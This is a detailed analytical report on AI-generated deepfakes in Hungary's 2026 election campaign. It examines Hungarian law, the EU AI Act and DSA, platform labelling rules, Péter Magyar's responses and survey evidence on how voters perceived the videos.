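Hungarian parties did not have to label the AI-generated attacks they published between October 2025 and April 2026. Hungary had no statute on AI in campaigns, and the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes only began on 2 August 2026, sixteen weeks after the election. But parties had to respect people's dignity and reputation, and Hungarian criminal law already covered false recordings. Magyar announced a criminal complaint against Balázs Orbán over the pension deepfake.

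### Hungarian law before the election

Hungarian law treats AI as a tool, according to Demény and colleagues, so a person who breaks the law with it is liable, whichever software they used. No rule required parties, private individuals, groups like NEM or media companies to label AI content, though media companies had to report accurately. The public broadcaster may have broken that accuracy rule when it aired NEM's invented street interview without a label.

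A person who appeared in a fake video had two main remedies. They could sue under section 2:42 of the Civil Code, the general rule protecting human dignity and personality rights, including reputation. They could also file a criminal complaint under section 226/A of the Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to produce a false audio or video recording that can damage someone's reputation.

Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, thought existing law was enough to act against Fidesz's images and videos. On 29 October 2025, the day after Balázs Orbán posted the pension deepfake, Polyák wrote on Facebook that nobody had to wait for the EU's AI rules. He said Hungarian law already had the concepts of reputation, honour, the right to one's own image and scaremongering, and someone only had to apply them.

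Polyák set out the argument more fully in an interview with Zsuzsanna Balázs, *A Fidesz már túllépett a szokásos bábjátékon* ("Fidesz has already gone beyond the usual puppet show"). Fidesz itself had added two offences to the Criminal Code more than a decade earlier, one for faking a recording and one for publishing it, after a scandal in the town of Baja. The news outlet HVG had published a video that seemed to show local people discussing how to rig an election for Fidesz, but it turned out a day later to be fake. In Polyák's view these offences also cover AI videos, because it makes no difference whether someone acts out a scene, edits a picture or generates one.

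Polyák also argued that labelling a video does not make it lawful. In his view, an image of Magyar as a dog on a chain violates Magyar's dignity, even though he is a public figure and even if a notice says the image is not real. By the same reasoning, Magyar could have sued over NEM's straitjacket video even if NEM had labelled it.

Polyák's four concepts fit some of the videos better than others. The pension deepfake and the altered rally footage are the clearest false recordings. The execution video is harder to classify because it shows no identifiable person whose reputation or image it could harm. That leaves only scaremongering, but the caption presented the scene as a forecast.

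The bigger problem was speed. Zsuzsanna Balázs asked what use a judgment would be two years later, when Hungarians would already be living with the consequences of the election. Polyák conceded that the law adapts slowly, but pointed out that no country had hired two hundred extra judges to handle online violations faster. He also did not want quicker rulings if they meant fewer safeguards. Demény and colleagues similarly criticise the Hungarian remedies for coming only after publication. Polyák makes a good case that Hungary had suitable laws, but they were much better at punishing the publisher of a campaign video than at stopping the video.

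### The complaint against Balázs Orbán

Balázs Orbán posted the pension deepfake under his own name, which should have made it a good test. Komuves reported that Magyar accused him of creating and publishing a defamatory fake video.

Balázs Orbán replied that Magyar wanted to silence people who revealed Tisza's real intentions. This defends the accusation against Tisza but not the recording. Proof that Tisza planned to cut pensions would have helped Balázs Orbán against a claim that he had lied about the party's policy, but it would not have made the video genuine. Demény and colleagues explain that fabrication is the essence of the offence.

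Magyar's case also had difficulties. The recording has to be capable of damaging a reputation, and wanting to tax some pensions is unpopular but hardly disgraceful. A defence lawyer could have argued that politicians often propose such things. Magyar could have answered that inventing a confession to turn pensioners against him attacked his good name, whatever the merits of the policy. He had also accused Balázs Orbán of creating the video, which would be harder to prove than publishing it, because the post was public but nobody has shown who made the footage.

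Polyák told Komuves that Hungarian civil and criminal law protected people against defamatory fake videos, but that this protection remained untested in court.

By early December 2026, no investigation, charge or judgment over the pension deepfake was publicly known. Reuters reported that Magyar would file a complaint, but it is unclear whether he did. If he did, the police or prosecutors may have rejected it without announcing the decision.

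Slow courts are at most part of the explanation. Balázs Orbán posted the video more than five months before the election, and Tisza obtained its first ruling on the 600-page programme just seven weeks after Index wrote about it. But that case was a claim for a press correction against a news site, which is simpler than a criminal case against the then prime minister's political director. Magyar, the alleged victim, is now prime minister, and Balázs Orbán, who would be the suspect, was campaign chief of the defeated party. If prosecutors took up the case now, Fidesz would probably call it revenge.

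### The AI Act on election day

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. On 12 April 2026, its list of prohibited practices and its rules for developers of general-purpose AI models already applied, but its disclosure rules and rules for high-risk systems did not.

The prohibition closest to covering the attacks on Magyar applies to AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The pension deepfake was deceptive, but the rule also requires that the technique materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that it cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An authority would have had to show that the video could change people's decisions in this way and that voting differently because of a lie counts as significant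 harm. It is doubtful that a single 38-second video would have met these conditions. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two disclosure rules in Article 50 are relevant here. Companies that provide AI generators must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark, so that software can recognise it as artificial even if viewers can't see the mark. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial, no later than when a viewer first sees it. This second duty applies to parties, politicians and companies, but not to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

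The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, although reports of a "delay" to the Act have caused some confusion about the date. The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendment moved the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission has also published guidelines on the transparency rules, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content.

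### Deepfakes, not all political ads

Under the AI Act, whether viewers must see a notice depends on whether the content is a deepfake, not on whether it is political or paid promotion. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Global Voices described the rule too broadly when it wrote during the campaign that the Act requires clear labels on AI-generated political ads.

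News reports repeated the mistake when the duty took effect. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) said that any image or text created with AI needs a label. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) was more accurate because it limited the duty to content that looks authentic but is not.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

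No court has applied these rules to the Hungarian videos, which all appeared before August 2026. If someone published the same videos today, a plain reading of Article 50 would give roughly the following results.

| Video | AI notice during the campaign | Visible disclosure under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Magyar on pensions | None | Required |
| Magyar smashing the cardboard Orbán | A spoken warning, which Fidesz cut | Required |
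| István Kapitány speaking a distorted quote | An inconspicuous label | Required, and it must be clear |
| Von der Leyen's telephone call | In Orbán's caption, none from NEM | A light notice at most |
| The execution of a soldier | None reported | Uncertain |
| NEM's cartoon with a fox | Not recorded | Not required |

The execution video, the most disturbing of the campaign, might not need a label even now. It looks real, but the soldier and his family do not exist. One could argue that it resembles existing things, such as the Hungarian uniform, or an event, but no such execution had taken place, and the caption told viewers so.

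Article 50 applies to whoever uses the AI system, and Demény and colleagues point out that the Act does not explicitly cover those who only help to distribute the result. If a contractor made the telephone video and delivered it with a proper notice, NEM might not break the Act by reposting it without the notice.

### Why a video generator is not high-risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their providers will have to assess whether the systems comply, manage risks, check data quality and arrange human oversight. The software behind the attacks on Magyar almost certainly falls outside this category.

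The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, as stated in its instructions and marketing. Fidesz's execution video came partly from Google's AI models, which Google offers for making all kinds of videos. One customer's campaign video does not make them election systems. A service designed and sold for persuading individual voters would fit the classification much better.

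A lawyer could try to get around this by arguing that a party that uses a video generator to win votes has changed the system's intended purpose and made it high-risk. Under the Act, anyone who does that to a general system takes over the provider's obligations. The argument seems weak if the party simply enters prompts and posts the results, because it has made a video and not a new system. It would be stronger if the party built its own tool on top of the generator, for example to produce a different attack for each voter. Either way, the rules will not apply until December 2027.

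### What EU law requires of platforms

The AI Act largely leaves out distribution, so a platform's responsibility for deepfakes depends mainly on the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for elections and take effective measures to reduce those risks. The DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one such measure but does not require it in every case. A related code of conduct on disinformation, whose specific commitments are voluntary, calls on services to warn users about deepfakes and to detect them proactively.

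Platforms must also let people report illegal content. A deepfake that breaks Hungary's law against publishing a false recording counts as illegal content, and the authorities can ask a platform to remove it. But Polyák said that anyone who complains to Facebook or YouTube about something other than copyright, such as disinformation, can be almost certain of getting no answer.

The EU regulation on political advertising, which Meta and Google avoided by leaving the market, requires a separate label. The label must identify the ad as political, name its sponsor and the election it concerns, and disclose whether the advertiser targeted it at particular people. It must also link to further details such as the amount spent. Platforms may target such ads online only with personal data that people have provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent.

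The advertising regulation does not require ads to disclose whether AI made the picture, so an ad could fully comply and still contain an undisclosed deepfake, at least before August 2026. NEM's ads carried neither a political advertising notice nor an AI notice, because Meta did not initially treat them as political and the AI Act's disclosure duty had not yet begun.

### The platforms' own rules

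Before August 2026, whether a viewer saw an AI label depended on the publisher and the platform's rules. Demény and colleagues describe three different approaches.

- **Meta** announced in 2024 that it would label deepfakes rather than remove them. It adds an "AI info" label when it detects standard technical signs of AI or when the uploader discloses it.
- **TikTok** requires creators to label AI content and bans misleading content that misrepresents what a public figure has done. Its examples of election misinformation mostly concern the voting process, such as content that could stop people from voting.
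- **YouTube** requires creators to declare AI content when they upload it. It removes videos that misrepresent a candidate even if they have a label, but its general threshold is a "serious risk of egregious harm", which it does not define precisely.

Under the platforms' written rules, the pension deepfake had a better chance of staying up on Facebook, where Balázs Orbán posted it, than on TikTok or YouTube. It is unclear how strictly the platforms enforced these rules. Investigations cited by Demény and colleagues suggest that most AI content on Meta's platforms had no label.

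Meta explained its reasoning in only one campaign case, the eight-second clip of Magyar complaining about robocalls. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), 209 users reported the clip within three weeks. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the clip up. The clip had more than 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, almost half of them laughing.

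Meta said it did not label the clip because it seemed intended as comedy and because its owner had posted it "well in advance of a critical event", meaning the April election. The second reason is hard to defend, because it would also have excused the pension deepfake, which appeared a week earlier.

EFCSN told the Board that Lakmusz had identified the person who posted the clip as István Szakács, an influencer who had trained at the pro-Fidesz Megafon. In 2023 Szakács called himself a member of Megafon's team, though not one of its official faces. EFCSN also corrected the Board's description of the subject. The clip showed Magyar raging about the leak of personal data from Tisza's app, one of the main news stories of that week, not about robocalls in general. Neither point shows that Fidesz ordered the clip, but both make Meta's view of it as harmless comedy less convincing.

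EFCSN argued that Meta's threshold for labelling was too high. Meta adds an informative label only if content "creates a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter. The fact-checkers wanted a label wherever there was a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, including in satire and outside election periods. They made the good point that a label does not ruin a joke. They were less consistent about how easy labelling would be, writing that it could cost platforms practically nothing per item but also that, to their knowledge, no technology reliably detects and labels AI content.

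The user deleted the post before the Board decided the case, and on 12 May 2026 the Board announced that it could no longer review it. In a separate case, the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave up a post without a "High Risk AI" label. It called on Meta to write separate rules for AI content and invest in better detection. Meta must respond to such recommendations but does not have to follow them.

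### Labels that viewers could miss

The labels ranged from Viktor Orbán's plain caption on the telephone video to Balázs Hidvéghi's small notice on the deepfake of Kapitány, but the pension video had no label, even though it needed one most.

EFCSN reports that many creators in the campaign disclosed their use of AI only at the very end of a caption. Facebook shortens long captions, so users would see the notice only if they clicked "see more", which someone scrolling is unlikely to do. Such a notice would probably fail the AI Act's requirement that disclosure be clear and come no later than the first exposure.

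The Oversight Board noted that the European Parliament had expressed concern before the election about the "increasing use of unlabeled AI-generated political content in Hungary". The missing labels were only part of the problem. Viewers could have learned from a clear label on the pension deepfake that Magyar had not spoken the words, but not whether he wanted to cut pensions.

### Hungarian law since the change of government

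Hungarian lawmakers had known about the danger for some time. *Deepfake technológia és jog*, a 2024 briefing by the parliamentary library (Országgyűlési Könyvtár), recorded experts' fears that people would use malicious deepfakes for political purposes. The bill that Orbán's AI commissioner had wanted before the election never became law.

Magyar promised a tougher law while in opposition. After a pro-government influencer used a picture with a photoshopped Ukrainian flag, he wrote that a Tisza government would "criminalize such and similar falsifications" and that an independent media authority would be able to shut down outlets that published them. *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine*, an article in the pro-Fidesz magazine Hungarian Conservative, reports the pledge and accuses Magyar of sharing a manipulated video himself two days later.

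It is unclear whether Magyar's government has turned any of this into law since May 2026. A new criminal offence may not be necessary. If Polyák is right, the Criminal Code already covers both a photoshopped flag and a deepfake, and a new offence would do little for victims unless police and courts enforced it faster than the existing ones. The power to close media outlets would be new and much more dangerous, because a future government could use it against its critics.

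In May 2026 NKI, a Hungarian government body, published a paper on deepfakes, *Szórakozástól a jogsértésig* ("From entertainment to breaking the law"). It warns that it is becoming much harder to tell whether content comes from AI. The paper is not legislation, and the only change that certainly applies to Hungarian parties is the EU's disclosure duty, which took effect in August without needing a Hungarian statute.

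## How Magyar and others answered

Magyar announced legal action over both the pension deepfake and the telephone video, but no ruling on either became public before the vote. His other responses were political, and he posted many of them on Facebook. Fidesz's strategists thought he used the site far better than they did, according to Direkt36's *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026), an investigation of the party's campaign based on interviews with nearly twenty anonymous insiders.

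### Warnings before the attacks

Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, describe how Magyar repeatedly told supporters to expect smears, sometimes drawing on leaks and inside information. Researchers call this pre-bunking, which means warning people about an expected false claim or attack before it appears. Supporters then recognise the attack when it comes and are less likely to treat it as a revelation.

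On 6 March 2026, the investigative outlet VSquare reported that election specialists linked to Russian military intelligence were already in Budapest to help Orbán. Two days later, Magyar published an open letter urging Russia's leaders, through their ambassador, to keep out of the election. On 15 March, he had the crowd at his Budapest rally chant "Russians go home", as Hungarians had in 1956. *How Péter Magyar Counters Russian Election Fixers* (Soltész, 2026) treats the chant as pre-bunking. According to Daily News Hungary's *Péter Magyar gears up for a new cooperation with Putin*, Magyar predicted at a press conference after the rally that the smear campaigns, now aided by AI, would intensify in the coming weeks.

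He reportedly also warned, more specifically, that fourteen AI videos defaming a Tisza candidate and the candidate's family were finished and would appear mainly on TikTok, through fake accounts. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a reader who was relaying a report in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in a comment under the Daily News Hungary article. It is unclear whether the videos ever appeared.

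Lakmusz's *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated* identified 17 TikTok channels, all launched in March, on which AI characters attacked Tisza. The characters included a young girl, an elderly professor and a version of Magyar injected with "truth serum". The channels reached tens of thousands of people, and six had disappeared by the time Lakmusz published. The channels matched the warning about new TikTok accounts and AI, but not the detail about a candidate's family.

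A warning that smears will get worse is hard to disprove, and it may lead supporters to dismiss accurate criticism. Demény and colleagues describe a related problem called the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Magyar was right about the pension video, because he had not said the words. But a supporter who had learned to expect smears could also have ignored the fact-checkers who corrected Magyar's own figures.

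### Jokes about the videos

*Breaking the Spell* lists "memeing the machine", its term for Magyar turning AI propaganda into content of his own, among the notable features of the campaign. For example, he suggested that Orbán film the telephone call again, this time with Putin, and answered the tax claims by promising to tax only domestic zebras. The jokes gave his supporters something to share that made Orbán look ridiculous, whereas a denial would have kept people talking about von der Leyen's orders or Tisza's taxes.

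Magyar was more serious about the other videos. He threatened to file a criminal complaint over the pension deepfake and demanded an apology for the execution video. That was sensible, since a joke about the pension video might have left some pensioners wondering whether he had really said what it showed.

Magyar also posted so much that the attacks had to compete with his posts. *Breaking the Spell* describes a stream of rallies, livestreams, memes and material made by supporters, and quotes one contributor as saying that he "flooded the zone back, but with a different agenda." Some of his posts had no obvious political content. In Magyar Nemzet's *Weekend Results* (2025), the pro-government commentator Dániel Bohár mocked his photos with cats and his cooking posts, which Bohár thought might earn "a few likes".

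### Back to hospitals and prices

Fidesz began trying to draw Magyar into other arguments before the AI videos. In early 2025 Orbán's government moved to ban the Budapest Pride parade and to crack down on civil society groups and independent media. Direkt36 reports that this was partly a trap, because if Magyar defended Pride alongside liberal voters, Fidesz could present him as part of George Soros's network. Magyar dismissed the subjects as irrelevant and stayed out of the debates.

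In April 2024, a digital team of 15 to 20 people at Fidesz headquarters began going through Magyar's speeches and interviews for anything the party could use. The same team had helped in 2022, when the opposition's candidate for prime minister, Péter Márki-Zay, said he would even give Ukraine military aid if NATO decided on it. Fidesz turned that remark into the claim that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war. The team found nothing comparable in Magyar's hours of speeches.

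This may help explain why the AI videos so often showed Magyar saying things he had not said. In 2022 Fidesz had a real sentence to distort, but for the pension deepfake it had to use other people's remarks. Direkt36's sources do not make that connection, and Fidesz had other reasons to use AI. Balázs Orbán wanted to copy Donald Trump's 2024 campaign by fighting daily battles and "dominating every moment", which requires a lot of material.

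Magyar kept talking about hospitals, schools, trains, childcare and the cost of living. During heat waves he toured hospitals with a thermometer to show how hot the wards were. He illustrated corruption with the yachts, Ferraris and castles of businessmen close to the state who had grown rich. According to *Breaking the Spell*, he visited more than 700 towns and villages, sometimes holding more than five events in a day. In mid-March he was planning at least 150 more stops before the vote, up to eight a day.

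These subjects were harder for Fidesz to fake or deny because voters could compare what Magyar said with their local hospital or their own shopping bill. But Magyar did not shift the campaign as a whole to these subjects. Election observers from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), found in their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that Fidesz's messages on Ukraine and the EU dominated the debate and that domestic policy got less attention.

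### The refused debate

Orbán also used the accusation that Magyar was a puppet as a reason not to debate him. Long before the puppet videos, in September 2024, Magyar planned to challenge Orbán in the European Parliament, where Orbán was due to speak. Among other things, he wanted to ask why Hungary's public media, with a budget of 140 billion forints a year, had not invited him to a live programme since February. Telex's *Péter Magyar would debate Orbán in Strasbourg* (2024) pointed out that the session's format made it easy for Orbán to avoid a real exchange.

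In February 2026 Magyar challenged Orbán to a television debate. DW reported that Orbán had not replied by the middle of the month, and that Magyar was accusing him of being capable only of "agitation" and "threats". Magyar also claimed that the government spied on its opponents, and warned that if it could go through his private life, nobody else's was safe.

Daily News Hungary reported that Orbán's eventual reason was that Magyar was merely a puppet of Brussels. By that logic, the outlet wrote, Orbán should sit down with von der Leyen instead. Orbán had made the same argument in his speech on 14 February, when he said of the opposition parties that "our real opponents are their masters in Brussels".

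Orbán's argument that he wouldn't debate Magyar because Magyar was a puppet is circular. A debate would have let voters judge whether Magyar could answer for himself, but Orbán refused to hold one because he had already decided that Magyar couldn't. The accusation was also a new excuse, and it doesn't explain why Orbán avoided debates before. In an interview summarised in Daily News Hungary's *48 Days to the election*, Magyar said that Orbán had been avoiding such debates for twenty years, and Magyar was a member of Fidesz for most of that time.

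The AI videos showed Magyar taking orders from Kyiv, but he could point to his public criticism of Zelensky as evidence of his independence. Hungary was withholding its agreement to an EU loan to Ukraine, and on 5 March Zelensky suggested that he might give Ukraine's soldiers the address of whoever was blocking it, so that they could speak to this person "in their own language". Magyar condemned the remark as a threat against Orbán and, in the same statement, condemned Putin for threatening Hungary's gas supply. "No foreign state leader may threaten a single Hungarian citizen," he wrote, according to Daily News Hungary's *Péter Magyar*.

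ODIHR found that voters had almost no opportunity to compare the candidates directly because there were so few debates. Tisza was partly responsible. It was the only party with a national list that took part in none of the few local debates the observers attended, including those in Budapest, Litér and Tapolca. The sample is small, but the party's absence is hard to reconcile with Magyar's view that a debate between the leaders should be a matter of course.

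### The rival rallies of 15 March

On 15 March 2026, the anniversary of the 1848 revolution, Fidesz and Tisza each held a march in Budapest. Each leader accused the other of serving a foreign power. Orbán used the word "war" twenty times in his speech and told voters to choose who would form a government, "me or Zelenskyy". Magyar's supporters answered by chanting against the Russians.

A banner at the Tisza march showed Zelensky and Magyar with the words "Ukraine needs you!", and several reports presented it as Tisza's show of support for Ukraine. Lakmusz found that the banner most likely had nothing to do with the party. Unknown people had displayed the same poster at a Tisza march on 23 October 2025, where the party's volunteers tried to stop them. If someone did plant the banner, they used a real march to portray Magyar as Zelensky's ally, as the AI videos did with generated footage.

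The two sides also disagreed over who had drawn more people. The Hungarian Tourism Agency estimated the size of both crowds from mobile phone data. Government-controlled media presented its figures as official and precise, but Lakmusz said they were not.

ODIHR found that most claims of foreign interference, from both the authorities and the opposition, remained unsubstantiated during its observation. But Magyar's case was stronger than Orbán's. On 3 March Orbán said that Ukrainians were funding Tisza and that a written report to parliament's national security committee proved it. The government published no evidence for its claims of Ukrainian or EU interference while the observers were there. Magyar could cite press investigations, and later in March and in April several outlets published leaked communications between senior Hungarian and Russian officials. The Sovereignty Protection Office,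 a government body set up in 2023, dismissed the reports of planned Russian interference as foreign-backed disinformation.

The leaks documented close contacts with Moscow but did not prove that Russian agents were running a campaign in Budapest. Magyar's chant made the threat sound bigger than the online evidence suggested. That same week Lakmusz checked five fake videos from the Russian network Matryoshka and found that they had not reached a mass audience in Hungary. Orbán also had open support from abroad. On 7 April US Vice President JD Vance came to Budapest and praised him as "the single sound leader in Europe" on energy security.

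### Children and the war videos

The strongest protest from outside the parties concerned children. In January 2026 the Hungarian Child Rights Coalition sent parties and media recommendations for the campaign, above all to avoid frightening or violent material. After Fidesz's Budapest branch posted the execution video, the coalition responded on 27 February with its *Statement Regarding intimidating political campaigns that violate children's fundamental rights* (2026). The 22 organisations behind it included UNICEF Hungary and Kék Vonal, a foundation for children in crisis.

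The coalition warned that the video "can cause significant psychological burden for children", increase their anxiety and trigger lasting fear. It argued that publishing the video violated Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to protect children from abuse and neglect. It wanted such material removed at once and called on Hungary's ombudsman to make a public statement.

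The coalition warned of harm the video could cause, but cited no child who had been harmed, no survey and no count of calls to a helpline. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), summarising a Balkan Insight report of 3 March, puts the advocates' position more strongly than the coalition's own text does, as a warning that the videos were "causing real psychological trauma". Nobody knows how many children saw the video, because Facebook's play counts do not show viewers' ages.

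The warning is still reasonable because a young child may not understand that neither the girl in the video nor her father exists, and a label would not solve this. Press reports at the time mentioned no AI notice on the post, but ODIHR's observers recorded that Fidesz's official account had marked the video as AI-generated. The coalition argued that AI-generated children can have the same or very similar negative effects as real ones, so its objection would apply even to a clearly labelled video.

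The coalition had made the same complaint before the AI-generated attacks, when it protested against war-themed posters ahead of the 2024 European Parliament election. Parents could do even less about the posters, because children passed them on the way to school.

### AI and misleading claims from the opposition

Fidesz's opponents also used AI, though far less. Demény and colleagues identify the Democratic Coalition as the only significant opposition party to use AI videos. The party campaigned against voting rights for Hungarian citizens living abroad. Between 4 and 7 February 2026, Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the party, published six highly realistic AI videos in which Hungarians living abroad say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, with each exchange ending in mocking laughter.

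By 10 March each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 views, so the six together had between about 1 million and 1.8 million. That is at most as many as Orbán's post of the telephone video had, and a small fraction of the audience for NEM's cartoon. But the Ellenszél videos were more deceptive than the cartoon, because they looked like ordinary street interviews. They also encouraged voters to resent a whole group of people, while most of the videos about Magyar attacked a politician who could answer back. Lakmusz found that the party also exaggerated how much the register of voters abroad had grown.

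Tisza also used AI, but only a little. In October 2025 AFP reported that Magyar had posted unlabelled AI content, including a fake photo of himself in combat uniform. He told the agency that AI was acceptable if it was clearly visible and that anything else could be election fraud, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*. His standard relies on viewers to recognise AI, as did the excuses Fidesz's defenders made for its videos. However, Magyar's fake photo showed himself, while the pension deepfake showed a rival presenting an invented policy.

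His figures were sometimes wrong as well. In at least four Facebook posts he blamed the rise in fuel prices on taxes that he said had multiplied under Orbán, and claimed Hungarians paid 200 forints more tax on a litre of petrol than in 2010. Lakmusz calculated from European Commission data that the tax had risen by roughly 100 forints. Fact-checkers also found inaccurate claims in the long speeches that both leaders gave in February. Orbán, for example, credited his family policy with 200,000 additional births, which Lakmusz called highly misleading.

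### The case for Fidesz's campaign

Government supporters saw the campaign as a fair warning about a real danger, the war in a neighbouring country, and saw Magyar as too lightweight to deal with it. In Magyar Nemzet's *Fidesz Gains Momentum as Peter Magyar Falls Short* (2026), Fanni Lajkó, an analyst at the pro-government Center for Fundamental Rights, wrote that Hungarians knew war was "serious and dangerous" and that their security was not guaranteed. A colleague argued that Orbán knew the risks and could keep the country on a stable, independent path. Bohár similarly contrasted Magyar's cat photos with Orbán's efforts to bring world leaders to Budapest for peace talks.

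They also blamed Magyar for the tone. Magyar Nemzet's *Peter Magyar and His Allies Will Stop at Nothing* (2026), published on 3 January, accused him of escalating his campaign because he was losing. The newspaper contrasted him with a government that was introducing a fourteenth monthly pension, help for first-time home buyers and wider tax exemptions for mothers. It wrote that Tisza offered voters only opposition to the government.

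A governing party may fairly argue that its experience matters in wartime, and many voters agreed. That justifies talking about war, but not inventing statements by Magyar about pensions. The newspaper also based its confidence on a poll that gave Fidesz a 13-point lead, and it counted the supposed Tisza tax plans among Magyar's scandals, although Index later admitted they were not Tisza's.

### The hostility before AI

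There is little evidence of a new divide in Hungarian society, although Global Voices wrote that AI, combined with Orbán's divisive messages, "appears to be widening the divide". EDMO notes that the Russia-Ukraine war was the main theme of the government's campaign in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Only the emphasis changed, from "peace" to the "Brussels elite" and then to Ukraine. Direkt36's *The situation is tense* reports that Orbán compared journalists and civil activists to bugs that needed to be eliminated in early 2025, when Fidesz was just starting to use generative AI in earnest. Neither that comparison nor his "me or Zelenskyy" message required AI-generated video.

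ODIHR's more careful claim, that the AI videos "reinforced the highly polarized nature of the campaign discourse", fits the evidence better. AI let Fidesz and its allies show the old accusations as scenes, with Magyar's own face and voice, and the execution video itself became a subject of conflict. On 23 February someone complained to the EU authorities about an AI video featuring a child, calling it "emotional terror". However, nobody compared the attitudes of people who had seen the videos with those of similar people who had not, so the size of the effect is unknown.

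The hostility occasionally turned physical. ODIHR's observers list press reports of isolated incidents in Budapest and five other places, though they saw no violence themselves. One report described a man spitting on a Tisza activist and hitting her, and another described an attack on Fidesz activists in Pettend. Nothing connects these incidents to the AI videos. ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026) had already described frequent personal attacks and increasingly confrontational rhetoric about Ukraine and the EU.

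Some of the fear outlasted the campaign. A little over two months after the vote, Imre and Somfai (2026) visited some of the most pro-Fidesz villages and small towns in Hungary, most of them very poor, for *Béla októberre várja a háború begyűrűzését*. People there were slowly losing the belief that Orbán could not be wrong, but their fear of war and migrants was not fading easily. The Béla of the title expected the war to reach Hungary by October. It is impossible to say how much of that fear came from AI, because voters across the country had also received letters about the war from Orbán on official paper, and the public broadcaster had favoured his party.

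## Did the attacks work?

Nobody has measured how many votes the AI attacks won or lost for Fidesz. The best evidence on how Hungarians received them is a telephone survey that Political Capital commissioned. The pollster Medián interviewed 1,000 adults between 23 and 26 March 2026 and weighted their answers by gender, age, education and type of settlement to match the census. Demény and colleagues published the results on AI two days before the vote.

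| Answer | Share | Share of whom | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen political videos on social media that they thought were AI | 73% | All 1,000 respondents | ±2.8 |
| Saw such videos at least "fairly often" | 71% | The roughly 730 who had seen them | ±3.3 |
| Had at times been unsure whether a video was real | 52% | The same 730 | ±3.6 |
| Had once believed a video that turned out to be AI | 37% | Probably the same 730 | ±3.5 |
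| Thought they could recognise such videos | 63% | All respondents | ±3.0 |
| Found AI videos in politics entirely unacceptable | 90% | All respondents | ±1.9 |

Demény and colleagues give no margin of error. The margins in the table come from the usual formula for a simple random sample at the 95% confidence level, where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people who answered:

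margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for a survey of 1,000 people is at most 3.1 points before weighting, which usually widens it a little. Iránytű Intézet (2026), another pollster, stated the same maximum for its telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarians a week later.

The 52% covers only people who had noticed AI videos, so it corresponds to about 38% of all adults. The base of the 37% is less clear, because Demény and colleagues write "respondents" in one passage but seem to mean only those who had seen such videos in another. Political Capital's July study of Fidesz's defeat uses the narrower base, which would mean that about 27% of adults knew they had been fooled at least once. The July study also describes the 73% as a share of social media users, which does not match the April report. It treats the viewers who were misled (over a third) and those left uncertain ("another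 52%") as separate groups, although they almost certainly overlap, because someone who was fooled once could easily have been unsure on another occasion.

As reported, none of the questions was specifically about Magyar or Fidesz. A respondent who had seen only the fake street interviews that helped the Democratic Coalition would count towards the 73%. The 37% is even broader because it could include people fooled by videos that weren't political. It also leaves out anyone who believed a fake and never found out.

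### Noticing AI and seeing it

When Medián asked people whether they had come across political videos they thought were AI-generated, 88% of Tisza supporters said yes, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Because the answers depended on what people believed was AI, the gap doesn't show that the videos mostly reached Magyar's voters. The figures could miss people who took the pension deepfake for a real speech and include people who wrongly suspected a genuine clip.

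Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of the videos. The share of people who had noticed them fell with age and rose with education, so differences in age and education between the parties' supporters could explain part of the gap. Or Fidesz supporters may have seen just as many but recognised fewer. On average they rated their ability to spot AI at 3.2 out of 5, while Tisza supporters rated theirs above 4. Magyar had also spent months telling his followers to expect fakes, which would have made them quicker to notice AI and perhaps to see it where there was none. In the Hungarian edition of the report, Political Capital acknowledges that the pattern may concern only people's perception of such content.

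The 35-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Demény and colleagues do not report how many supporters of each party Medián polled, but even if it polled only 300 Fidesz supporters, the margin of error on the 53% figure would be about six points.

An online survey could have measured exposure better by showing people stills from specific videos, then asking whether they remembered them and had thought the scenes were real. It could also have tested Political Capital's claim that Hungarians overestimate their ability to detect fakes. The evidence for this claim is that 63% trusted themselves to recognise AI videos, while only 14% thought the average user could. That suggests many people think they are better than average at spotting fakes, but nobody checked whether the 63% could actually do it.

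### Lakmusz and Political Capital on the videos' power

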